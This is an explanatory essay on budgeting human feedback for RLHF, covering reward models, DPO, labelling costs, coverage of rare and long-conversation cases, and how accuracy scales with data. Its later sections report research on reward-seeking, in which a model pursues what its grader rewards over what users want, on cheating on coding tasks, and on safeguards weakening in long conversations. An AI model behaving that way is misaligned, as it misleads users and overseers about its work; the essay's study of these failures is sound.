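# Quantity, quality and coverage in human feedback for training AI models

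## How human feedback trains a model, and what a feedback budget buys

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people judge better. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the first model then trains on those predictions. The method has roots in revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that an observer can infer people's goals from their choices. Researchers first applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to summarizing text. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

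RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They use RLHF and related methods to fit the model to human preferences, and a different kind of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. RLHF handles qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as tone and clarity.

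Those qualities need human judgment, which costs money. A developer with a fixed budget can pay for more judgments, more careful judgments, or judgments on a wider range of situations, but spending more on one leaves less for the others.

### From a prompt to a trained model

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of a web page and often failed to do what users wanted. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user gives the model), and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers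 used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that predicts human preference. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

That last step used no new human labels, so whatever the language model learned there about human preferences came from the rankings, through the reward model. The effect was still large. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

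The basic unit of this data is the comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and at least one label marking which response is better. A ranking of several responses amounts to a set of comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026; Lambert's book has the same title), takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another gave the name Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The labeller chose the second answer.

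The label records only that choice. The labeller may have chosen the response for the correct name, the fuller sentence or the advice to check, and a reward model can separate these explanations only by training on many other comparisons in which these features don't all occur in the same response. A label also doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer is right. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both responses may be wrong, in which case the label marks the less bad one.

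Developers accept such limited information because most people can pick the better of two answers far faster than they can write a good one. But their choice doesn't record how much better that answer is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example in which a labeller always values type A responses at 1. The labeller values type B responses at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value in the other 60% and puts it at 0. Six in ten labels then favour A, although B averages 4. Numerical ratings would capture how much better one response is than another, but people use rating scales inconsistently and find them harder work.

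### How a reward model learns from labels

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.2. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 75%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Scores of 102.3 and 101.2 would also give 75%.

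To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The training penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. In the example, a label for A carries a penalty of −log(0.75), or 0.29, and a label for B carries a penalty of −log(0.25), or 1.39. The less expected label, B, also changes the scores three times as much. If three in four labels favour A, the opposing changes balance when A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, and the scores stop moving.

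The formula therefore turns disagreement into a small difference in score, which is reasonable when two responses are close in quality. But a 75–25 split can also occur when one response is clearly better and the labellers are hurried, and the labels look the same in both cases.

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

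objective = average score − τ × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsensical text that scores well. This is an extreme form of over-optimization, in which the score rises while real quality falls.

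### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons and the same formula but skips the reward model. In place of a score it uses the change in the language model's own probabilities. Let p(A) be the probability that the model in training gives to response A, and p₀(A) the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. DPO sets

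r(A) = β × log(p(A) / p₀(A))

and does the same for B. It then puts both values into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly to make the labels probable. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The difference between the logarithms is log 4, or 1.39. With β at 1, the formula gives the chosen response an 80% chance of winning. With β at 0.1 it gives only 53%, and training keeps pushing. A small β thus lets the model move further from its starting point, much as a small τ does in the version with a reward model.

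DPO is simpler to run because it doesn't require training a second model or generating and scoring new answers during training. Lambert also describes its weaknesses. The basic version gives every comparison equal weight, regardless of how clear the preference is. It can lower the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, as long as the rejected one's falls further. It also learns from responses written by earlier or different models rather than from what the model being trained would now produce. Newer variants fix some of these problems. Lambert thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the initial model and the data, so someone buying feedback faces the same questions with either method.

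### The trade-off in collecting feedback

In a survey of the weaknesses of RLHF, Casper and colleagues write that there is an "inherent cost/quality tradeoff when collecting human feedback". Their example is long conversations, because a labeller needs much more time to judge the twentieth turn of a discussion than the answer to a one-line question. A developer must either accept fewer or hastier judgments or give the model little training on long conversations, so they argue that RLHF will tend to work less well on them.

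They class this problem as fundamental, meaning that only a method other than RLHF could remove it entirely. The label is a little strong for a constraint that applies to anything bought with limited money, and they concede that their line between fundamental and tractable problems isn't sharp. Better tools and better-chosen examples can get more useful feedback for each dollar, but a diverse set of demanding examples will still take more work than a uniform set of easy ones.

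"Quality" here combines label accuracy, which is how often the labels point to the better response, and coverage, which is how far the prompts and responses include those the model will meet and produce in use. A buyer pays for these separately, and a dataset can have accurate labels but cover only a narrow set of questions. The same budget also has to pay for the number of comparisons. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) makes a similar division when it compares public datasets by size, label noise and information content. Its measure of information content is narrower than coverage because it records only how much the two responses in a comparison differ from each other.

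No budget buys complete coverage. Users can type an unlimited variety of things, and a finite set of comparisons can only sample them.

### The budget as an equation

A simple equation connects the money to the data:

budget = comparisons × (cost of preparing one + labels per comparison × cost of a label)

Preparing a comparison means obtaining the prompt and the two responses. This may cost almost nothing when the prompt comes from a log of past use and a model generates the responses, but it costs a lot when an expert has to invent a realistic problem and carry on a conversation about it first. The number of labels per comparison is a separate choice. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset, the vendor had three to five people judge each pair independently, so the 7,118 comparisons that remained after filtering needed at least 21,000 labels.

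*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) considers comparisons in which one response is the best of N candidates. It recommends a larger N, which puts more effort into each comparison, when human labels are the bottleneck. It recommends a smaller N and more comparisons when labels are cheap and generating responses is the main expense.

Real prices vary widely. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the price of a human comparison from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples, or between $1.30 and $1.55 each for labour alone. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one piece of human preference data at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of AI feedback, where a model gives the label instead of a person, at less than a cent. Experts cost far more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour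 to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys. At that rate, six minutes of reading and judging costs $40.

The equation leaves out some expenses. Someone has to write the labelling instructions, screen the labellers and deal with the vendor, however many comparisons the developer buys. Developers also discard some of the data they buy. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, which he counts as a smaller one, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out what a good comparison looks like. If a team discards a fifth of its data, each comparison it keeps has cost 25% more than the invoiced price.

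### An example with $600,000

A hypothetical team has $600,000 to spend on labels and the material to be labelled. All its figures are invented, but they are close to the prices above. The team can buy ordinary comparisons, each with a short prompt and two short answers, or long expert conversations, in which a specialist works through a problem with the model and then a specialist judges two possible replies. In both cases, labellers choose the better response 75% of the time, so the noise rate, the share of labels that point to the worse response, is 25%.

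| | Ordinary comparison | Long expert conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing one | $2 | $60 |
| Cost of a label | $4 | $40 |
| Total cost with one label | $6 | $100 |
| Number that $600,000 buys | 100,000 | 6,000 |
| Labels expected to point to the better response | 75,000 | 4,500 |
| Labels expected to point to the worse response | 25,000 | 1,500 |

One long conversation costs as much as nearly 17 ordinary comparisons. If the team splits its budget equally between the two, it gets 50,000 ordinary comparisons and 3,000 long conversations. Adding a second label to every ordinary comparison raises the cost of each from $6 to $10, so the whole budget buys 60,000 instead of 100,000. A second label raises the cost of a long conversation from $100 to $140, a smaller proportional increase because preparation accounts for most of the original $100.

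The flat 75% is a simplification. Labellers do better when one response is plainly worse and do little better than chance when the two are nearly equal, and an expert judging a long exchange may be more or less reliable than a crowd worker judging a short one. In three well-known projects that Casper and colleagues cite, two labellers, or a labeller and a researcher, chose the same response 63% to 77% of the time. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but these rates make it plausible that a substantial share of labels are wrong.

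The same money buys 94,000 more comparisons when spent on ordinary ones than on long conversations. But this count gives a comparison about a recipe the same weight as one about the last stage of a legal negotiation. The long conversations are worth their price only if users will bring the model problems like the negotiation and the ordinary comparisons do not teach it how to handle them.

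## Deciding which situations the feedback must cover

No developer can list everything users will ask, so a natural way to choose prompts is to draw them at random from past requests. Common situations then appear in the feedback about as often as they do in use. Rare ones often don't appear at all, even though a bad answer does the most harm in some of them, such as medical emergencies.

### How a random sample misses rare situations

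Suppose a situation makes up a share f of all requests. One random prompt misses it with probability 1 − f, and n random prompts all miss it with probability

(1 − f)^n

For small f this is very close to exp(−f × n), which falls to 5% when n reaches about 3/f. So about 3/f prompts give a 95% chance of at least one example. A situation that makes up 1 in 1,000 requests needs about 3,000 prompts, and one that makes up 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000.

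The hypothetical team with $600,000 could buy 100,000 ordinary comparisons at $6 each. For a situation that arises in 1 in 100,000 prompts, f × n is 1, so the chance of having no example is exp(−1), or 37%. The chance of having exactly one is also 37%, and a reward model learns little from one example when a quarter of the labels are wrong. To expect 100 examples, the team would have to label 10 million random prompts, which would cost $60 million.

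Even a rare situation comes up constantly on a large service. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* that users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or roughly 2.6 billion a day. At that volume, something that happens in 1 of 100,000 messages happens about 26,000 times a day. On a small service with a million messages a day, it would happen ten times.

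Rare situations also add up. If 1,000 situations each account for 1 in 100,000 requests, together they make up 1% of requests. A random sample of 100,000 prompts would miss about 368 of them. Spending another $600,000 on a second sample of the same size would still leave about 135 without an example.

Combinations are rarer still. If 1 in 2,000 requests concerns an overdose and 1 in 100 is in Vietnamese, then about 1 in 200,000 is a Vietnamese request about an overdose, provided the two are unrelated. There would be a 61% chance that none of the team's 100,000 prompts is such a request.

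### Estimating what a sample has missed

The team can't count situations it has never seen, but it can estimate how often they will come up. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The team sorts its n prompts into kinds, counts the kinds that appear exactly once, and calls that number N₁. The Good–Turing estimate is then

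share of future requests that are of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one prompt from the sample and treat it as a new request. It is of an unseen kind only if no other prompt in the sample is of that kind, meaning the kind appeared exactly once. If we do this for each of the n prompts in turn, the removed prompt is of an unseen kind in N₁ cases.

In the example with 1,000 rare situations, about 368 would appear exactly once. If every common kind appears many times, the estimate is 368/100,000, or 0.37%. The true figure is also about 0.37%, because about 368 situations are missing and each makes up 1 in 100,000 requests. A service with a million requests a day would get about 3,700 daily requests of a kind with no example in the feedback.

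The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind of prompt. It is 100% if the team sorts so finely that every prompt is unique, and zero if the team sorts prompts only into questions and instructions. A sensible rule is to count two prompts as the same kind when the same behaviour would be right for both. The estimate also assumes that future requests resemble past ones, so it can't be used to predict what happens when a product launches in a new country.

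Even a good estimate doesn't show whether the missing 0.37% is requests for obscure recipes or messages from people in danger. People who know the product and its risks have to list the situations that matter, and then the team has to find prompts for them.

### Where the prompts come from

Logs of past use are the closest match to future use. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT's rankings came from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers kept at most 200 from any one user so that a few heavy users would not dominate. Logs underrepresent tasks a model does badly, because people stop asking for them. A new product has no logs. OpenAI's contractors wrote many of the earliest prompts because few people were yet sending GPT-3 instructions.

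Prompts written by labellers can fill a known gap quickly, but they cover only the situations labellers think of. Casper and colleagues note that conversations produced for data collection, whether people hold them with a model or write them without one, may not match any particular pattern of use.

Public collections are cheaper. WildChat, for example, contains real conversations from people who used a free chatbot and agreed to share their chats. Its users may not resemble a developer's customers, and the raw data needs a lot of cleaning. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models, began with 5,551 prompts from several sources. Filtering and removing duplicates cut the total by 39%, to 3,371.

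Adversarial prompts come from people or programs trying to make the model fail. They expose serious failures far more often than ordinary prompts do, but they don't show how common those failures are in ordinary use.

AI models can also write prompts. The OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) listed fifteen desirable traits and twelve subject areas, and used a language model to write conversations that combined a trait with an area. For the trait of planning around possible harm, a health conversation might involve stopping a medication safely, and an engineering one might involve a risky software update. Writing conversations for all 180 combinations by hand would be slow, but the combinations still include only the traits and areas that the researchers thought to list.

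Because unlabelled prompts cost almost nothing, a developer with large logs can also search millions of them for a rare situation and pay to label only what it finds. Suppose it searches 30 million requests for a situation that occurs in 1 in 100,000, so that about 300 examples exist. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other requests returns 270 real examples and about 30,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged prompts is genuine, but if a quick check costs 10 cents, the developer pays about $3,000 in total, or $11 for each real example. Labelling random prompts until one turned up would cost $600,000 on average.

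The classifier will tend to miss examples least like those used to build it. It is more likely to overlook a user who mentions chest pain halfway through a question about gym equipment than one who asks about heart attacks, so the team still needs some prompts from specialists who know what such cases look like.

### Reserving money for rare, serious situations

Casper and colleagues recommend examples that follow the pattern of real use but include more of the cases that are difficult for the reward model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also select harder prompts, but at a later stage, when the reward model is already scoring new answers. They do so because harder prompts give a language model less opportunity to raise its score by exploiting the reward model's faults.

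Difficulty and seriousness are different, and either can get more of the budget. The standard tool is stratified sampling, which survey statisticians use to study small groups. They divide the population into groups, called strata, and choose how many people to sample from each instead of leaving those numbers to chance.

Suppose the team lists 40 rare, serious situations that together make up 1 in 1,000 requests. It reserves a fifth of its budget for them and pays specialists $100 for each comparison, the price of a long expert conversation in the earlier example. It spends the rest on ordinary comparisons drawn from the other requests in the log.

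| | Random sample only | With $120,000 reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | about 99,900 | 80,000 |
| Comparisons on the 40 situations | about 100 | 1,200 |
| Average for each situation | 2.5 | 30 |

The team gives up a fifth of its ordinary comparisons and gets twelve times as many comparisons on the situations that worry it most. The gain is even larger for the rarest of the 40 situations, since a random sample might include none of them.

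The dataset now exaggerates how common these situations are. They make up 1.48% of the comparisons but only 0.1% of requests. To correct for this, the team gives each comparison a weight:

weight = share of requests / share of the dataset

A comparison on one of the 40 situations gets a weight of 0.1/1.48, or about 0.07, and an ordinary comparison gets a weight of 99.9/98.52, or about 1.01. A weighted average then estimates how well the reward model would do in actual use.

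That average can be misleading by itself. If the reward model picks the better response in 76% of ordinary test comparisons but only 60% of the serious ones, the weighted average is 75.98%, and the failure is almost invisible. The team should therefore report the two results separately, and it needs enough serious comparisons to measure the lower one. At an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points with 100 test comparisons and 1.3 with 1,200.

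The team needs different weights for training. With the weights above, the 1,200 expensive comparisons would influence the reward model only as much as about 80 ordinary ones, which defeats much of the purpose of buying them. If the team decides that a mistake in one of these situations is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, it can multiply their weights by 100, so that they count for as much as about 8,000 ordinary comparisons, or 9% of the total. The team has to choose the figure of 100 itself, because no dataset supplies it, and should write down its reasons.

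*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) offers a method that doesn't require knowing the shares. At each training step, the algorithm reweights the current batch, within a set limit, so that the reward model's errors count as much as possible, then trains on the reweighted batch. In a batch of ten comparisons, each starts with a tenth of the weight. If the limit lets a tenth of the total weight move, the comparison the model predicts best drops to zero and the one it predicts worst counts double. The researchers trained on one large public collection and tested on two datasets of a different kind. Average accuracy improved, most clearly on reasoning.

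The method can give extra weight to labelling mistakes. It gives more weight to comparisons that are hard to predict, and a comparison may be hard to predict because it is unusual or because the labeller chose the worse response. Reweighting also cannot help with a situation that has no examples.

### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

How much a gap in coverage matters depends on how well reward models score material absent from their training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a general test of reward models, gives some evidence on this. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are human requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response among four.

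Reward models that led on the original RewardBench, which reused prompts from existing tests, scored 20 or more points lower on the new one. Much of that drop may come from the larger number of responses per prompt rather than from unfamiliar prompts. The old test had two responses per prompt and the new one has four, so the chance of guessing right fell from a half to a quarter. A model that picks the better response in 90% of two-way comparisons would pick the best of four about 73% of the time if the three comparisons were independent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), a fall of 17 points with no change in ability.

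Comparing models' scores on the old and new tests gives better evidence that familiarity matters. The two sets of scores correlated fairly closely among reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, but less closely among other developers' models. The researchers suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the old test.

The scores also varied widely by type of task. The best model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1%, but it scored 96.7% on safety and only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without using the letter u. A developer who looked only at the average would not know which tasks to buy more feedback for.

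Rewording a familiar request can make it unfamiliar to a model. *RMGAP* measures how consistently reward models rank responses when the prompt is paraphrased, and the best averages were about 60%. This score measures consistency rather than accuracy, so it doesn't mean the models were wrong 40% of the time. It does suggest that a single wording covers a situation poorly, and that a team could use some of its 30 comparisons per situation to test different ways of describing the same problem.

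Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models in full RLHF training. The language model they started from averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60. But results dropped significantly when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the language model was training on. They dropped even more when the two models had different origins, such as Meta's Llama Instruct for one and the Allen Institute's Tulu for the other. A developer who buys feedback for one set of prompts therefore can't assume that the resulting reward model will work as well for another.

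The same study gives some support for mixing sources. Of two public collections of comparisons, Skywork's was more useful for safety and for keeping answers on topic, while Tulu's was better for factual accuracy. Combining them gave a higher average score than using either alone, with every starting model tested. The mixture presumably contained more comparisons too, so breadth may not explain the whole improvement. For mathematics, the choice of feedback made no clear difference. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was already strong at mathematics beat those built on 70-billion-parameter models that were weaker at it. A developer whose reward model is weak in an area like this may do better to change the starting model than to buy more comparisons.

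### Other languages

Language is one of the easiest gaps to foresee. OpenAI estimated that over 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found that their performance differed significantly between English and other languages. The models did better in languages with more available text and when the test was translated well.

Some of the measured gap may come from the translation used in the test. A clumsy translation can spoil the better answer or blur the difference between the two, and the reward model's judgment is then reasonable for the text it was given. Translating English comparisons to add coverage cheaply has the same problem. It also carries over English speakers' situations, including their laws, medicines and emergency numbers, and leaves out whatever only speakers of the other language would ask.

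### Long conversations

Long conversations are expensive to cover because a labeller has to read the whole exchange before judging the next reply. Suppose a conversation has 20 messages of 300 words each. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes 25 minutes, which costs $12.50 at $30 an hour, before the labeller reads either of the two replies. Producing the conversation costs even more, $60 in the earlier example.

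The labeller could compare two replies at every turn and so get many labels from reading one conversation. But all of those labels concern the same person with the same problem, so they cover a much narrower range of situations than the same number of separate conversations would. The number of possible conversations is also enormous. If a conversation could go in just three directions after each message, there would be more than a billion possible conversations after 19 messages.

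In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards were more reliable in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned thoughts of suicide, but after many messages over a long period, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. That same month, Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Their son had died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

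OpenAI's account fits the prediction by Casper and colleagues that RLHF would work less well on long conversations, but it doesn't prove that a lack of feedback is the cause. A model may also lose track of earlier messages as the text gets longer, and that could persist even with plenty of feedback. The two problems call for different fixes. To tell them apart, a developer could end short and long conversations with the same message and compare the answers, then repeat the test after training the model on feedback that includes long conversations.

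The case also shows the limits of using short examples to cover a serious situation. A dataset could contain thousands of comparisons in which a user mentions suicide in the first message and none in which the subject returns after 200 messages. Suicide would still be marked as covered on a list of topics, so the hypothetical team should record each conversation's length as well as its subject. The team can save most of the $60 for preparation by starting from logged conversations, with users' consent.

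### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Feedback on agents has to cover both the tasks and the models carrying them out, which can vary separately.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) tested both with a reward model trained to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. It measured how often the model scored a random successful run above a random failed one, where guessing would give 0.5. When the training data contained runs from only one agent model, this rate averaged 0.795 on runs from an unfamiliar agent model. With two agent models in the training data, it rose to 0.835, close to the rate of about 0.86 for familiar agent models. The tasks stayed the same, so the improvement came from the variety of agents.

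Training on a wider variety of tasks brought no such improvement. On a benchmark left out of the training, the reward model did no better than the same kind of network without the training, and sometimes did worse, no matter how many other benchmarks the training included. When a benchmark was included, a reward model trained on all the benchmarks did as well as one trained on that benchmark alone. A developer could therefore train one reward model for many kinds of agent task, but would have to collect examples of each kind.

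Agents that learn from automatic rewards can fail in a similar way. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to write plans for several artificial worlds, using a program to check the plans. The model did well on the worlds it had trained on but produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two new ones. It had learned the format and mostly chose actions that were possible, but it went in loops without getting closer to the goal. The researchers caution that they tested only one small model on two new worlds. Larger models may transfer more, but correct-looking steps are poor evidence that an agent can handle a new kind of task.

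### Does breadth always help?

The results so far favour broad coverage, but models sometimes generalise from narrow data. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code, though both were rare in its feedback. If a model applies what it has learned to new situations without further feedback, paying to teach it the same thing in each one is wasteful.

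The strongest evidence comes from the OpenAI study of beneficial traits, in which Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard course of reinforcement learning with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model that had the same amount of standard training, the model trained with health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health and significantly worse on one. Its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the reverse experiment, which left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests.

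Another of their experiments suggests why. The researchers kept the prompts from all the subject areas but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten tests, while the version with the original rewards improved significantly on seven. Varied prompts alone were not enough here, and the improvement depended on which behaviour the training rewarded.

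This result only partly supports narrow feedback. The health conversations made up just 5% of the training, and the rest was standard and the same for both models. The rewards came from detailed written criteria, which specify good behaviour more fully than a choice between two answers. The tests also mostly measured traits such as honesty. A model can learn to admit uncertainty from health questions and do the same when asked about law, but health questions can't teach it a court's filing deadlines.

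*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeats the main experiments with public models and new data. It reproduces the central results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with 100 training steps of 32 prompts each. The effects were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their data may not have been good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Developers can't yet count on this kind of transfer with any given model.

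Better rewards may also transfer further. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) trained a model on medical tasks, using a method that repairs faults in the reward. The model gained 6.6 points on a hard test of legal and financial work. A model trained on rewards from the same description, but without the repairs, gained only 1.2, so most of the improvement on that test came from the better reward. On a second professional test, the gains were 8.0 points with the repairs and 4.7 without. This is a reason for feedback buyers to get the labels right in a few areas before adding many more, at least when they want the model to learn good judgment in general.

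Broader coverage could even do harm. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, explains mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, if the amount of computing stays the same. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that, whatever its users want.

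Suppose a developer can run a million training attempts. If they are spread over 10 kinds of task, the model gets 100,000 attempts at each, enough to learn the particular skills for it. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets only 1,000 attempts at each. But the model can still practice a habit that helps on every task, such as looking for what the grader wants, in up to a million attempts. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches a similar hypothesis using a simplified model of the training process, in which even a habit that is very rare at the start can become dominant if training is varied enough.

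The argument applies equally to good habits. Honesty works across many tasks if the rewards consistently favour it, which may be what happened in the OpenAI experiment. The worry is that honest work and work that pleases the grader can get different scores, as when labellers reward a confident tone over a correct answer.

There is little direct evidence for the harmful version. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training. They taught each one that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this result and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose reinforcement learning used automatically checked answers. Both experiments compared different amounts of training, so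 neither tested whether the variety of tasks was the cause. A direct test would hold the amount of training fixed, change only the number of kinds of task, and measure how often each resulting model chooses what its grader would reward.

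## How much is gained by collecting more comparisons

In most measurements, each doubling of the number of comparisons adds roughly the same small amount to a reward model's accuracy. The first 10,000 comparisons therefore improve accuracy much more than the next 10,000, and each further gain of the same size takes about twice as many new comparisons as the last.

### What a doubling buys

The oldest measurements come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which reports results for reward models of seven sizes trained on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on comparisons kept out of training by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions by searching the web, reports that doubling the comparisons added about 1.8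 points, while doubling the size of the reward model added only about 0.4.

A formula from 2022 combines the two effects. It describes reward models that learned from crowd workers' choices of the more helpful reply in a conversation:

accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 100 billion) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling D adds 0.015 × 0.693, or 1.04 percentage points. With base-10 logarithms, it would add only 0.45. The natural logarithm is almost certainly right, because the formula's source elsewhere gives log(64) as about 4.2. On that basis, doubling the data adds about as much as making the reward model 4.4 times as large.

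These numbers are dated, since the models were much weaker than today's. The researchers also found no such simple pattern when they trained on the summarization comparisons. But *AgentRM* (2025) also reports equal gains per doubling, with no sign of levelling off, for a reward model trained on automatically labelled steps from agents' tasks.

When each doubling of the data adds the same amount of accuracy, the price of one more point rises in proportion to the number of comparisons a team already has. Under the 2022 formula, gaining a point takes 95% more comparisons. At $6 each, the hypothetical team would pay about $57,000 for that point if it has 10,000 comparisons and about $570,000 if it has 100,000.

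The pattern doesn't hold for very small datasets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Larger reward models needed nearly as many before they did noticeably better. A pilot with 500 comparisons could therefore show almost no benefit even if the full plan is good.

### Reading an accuracy figure

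Accuracy here means agreement with held-out labels, and some of those labels are wrong. If a quarter of them mark the worse response as better, a perfect reward model scores only 75%. A reward model that is right 80% of the time scores 65% (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), and one that is right 82% of the time scores 66%. At this noise rate, a one-point gain in measured accuracy reflects a two-point gain in true accuracy, so small measured gains can understate how much the additional comparisons help.

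Meta's is the largest human dataset with a published trend showing how reward models improve as comparisons are added. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the models were still improving when collection ended. Meta measured the trend on its own weekly batches, which came to about 1.4 million comparisons. The figure of 2.9 million often cited for this result includes 1.5 million from public datasets. Each batch also contained responses from a newer version of the chat model, so the type of data changed along with the amount.

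Even with all this data, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched only 63.2% of the labels on the company's own helpfulness test. The 2022 formula gives about 72% for 80,000 comparisons, but Meta's test included many close calls, so the lower figure doesn't mean that its data was worse. The reward model matched 80.7% of labels when the labeller had called one response significantly better, and 54.7% when the labeller had called the difference negligible or was unsure. The Meta researchers considered the clear cases the most important for improving the chat model. A team that tracks only average accuracy could pay for thousands of comparisons that improve guesses about near-ties.

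### Larger datasets and unfamiliar tests

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on increasing amounts of data from four public preference datasets, which ranged from about 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The starting models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset rose with the amount of training data, though larger reward models gained less from each doubling. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave the largest average gains, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling.

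They then tested the same reward models on the original RewardBench. For most datasets and kinds of task, adding data did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, SafeRLHF for safety, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection on helpfulness and harmlessness, for reasoning.

Shen and colleagues add that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, but they don't name the task. It was most likely safety, and it can't have been reasoning, because HH-RLHF led throughout on reasoning. The result supports collecting data on the right subject, but it doesn't show that 10,000 good comparisons generally beat 140,000 ordinary ones.

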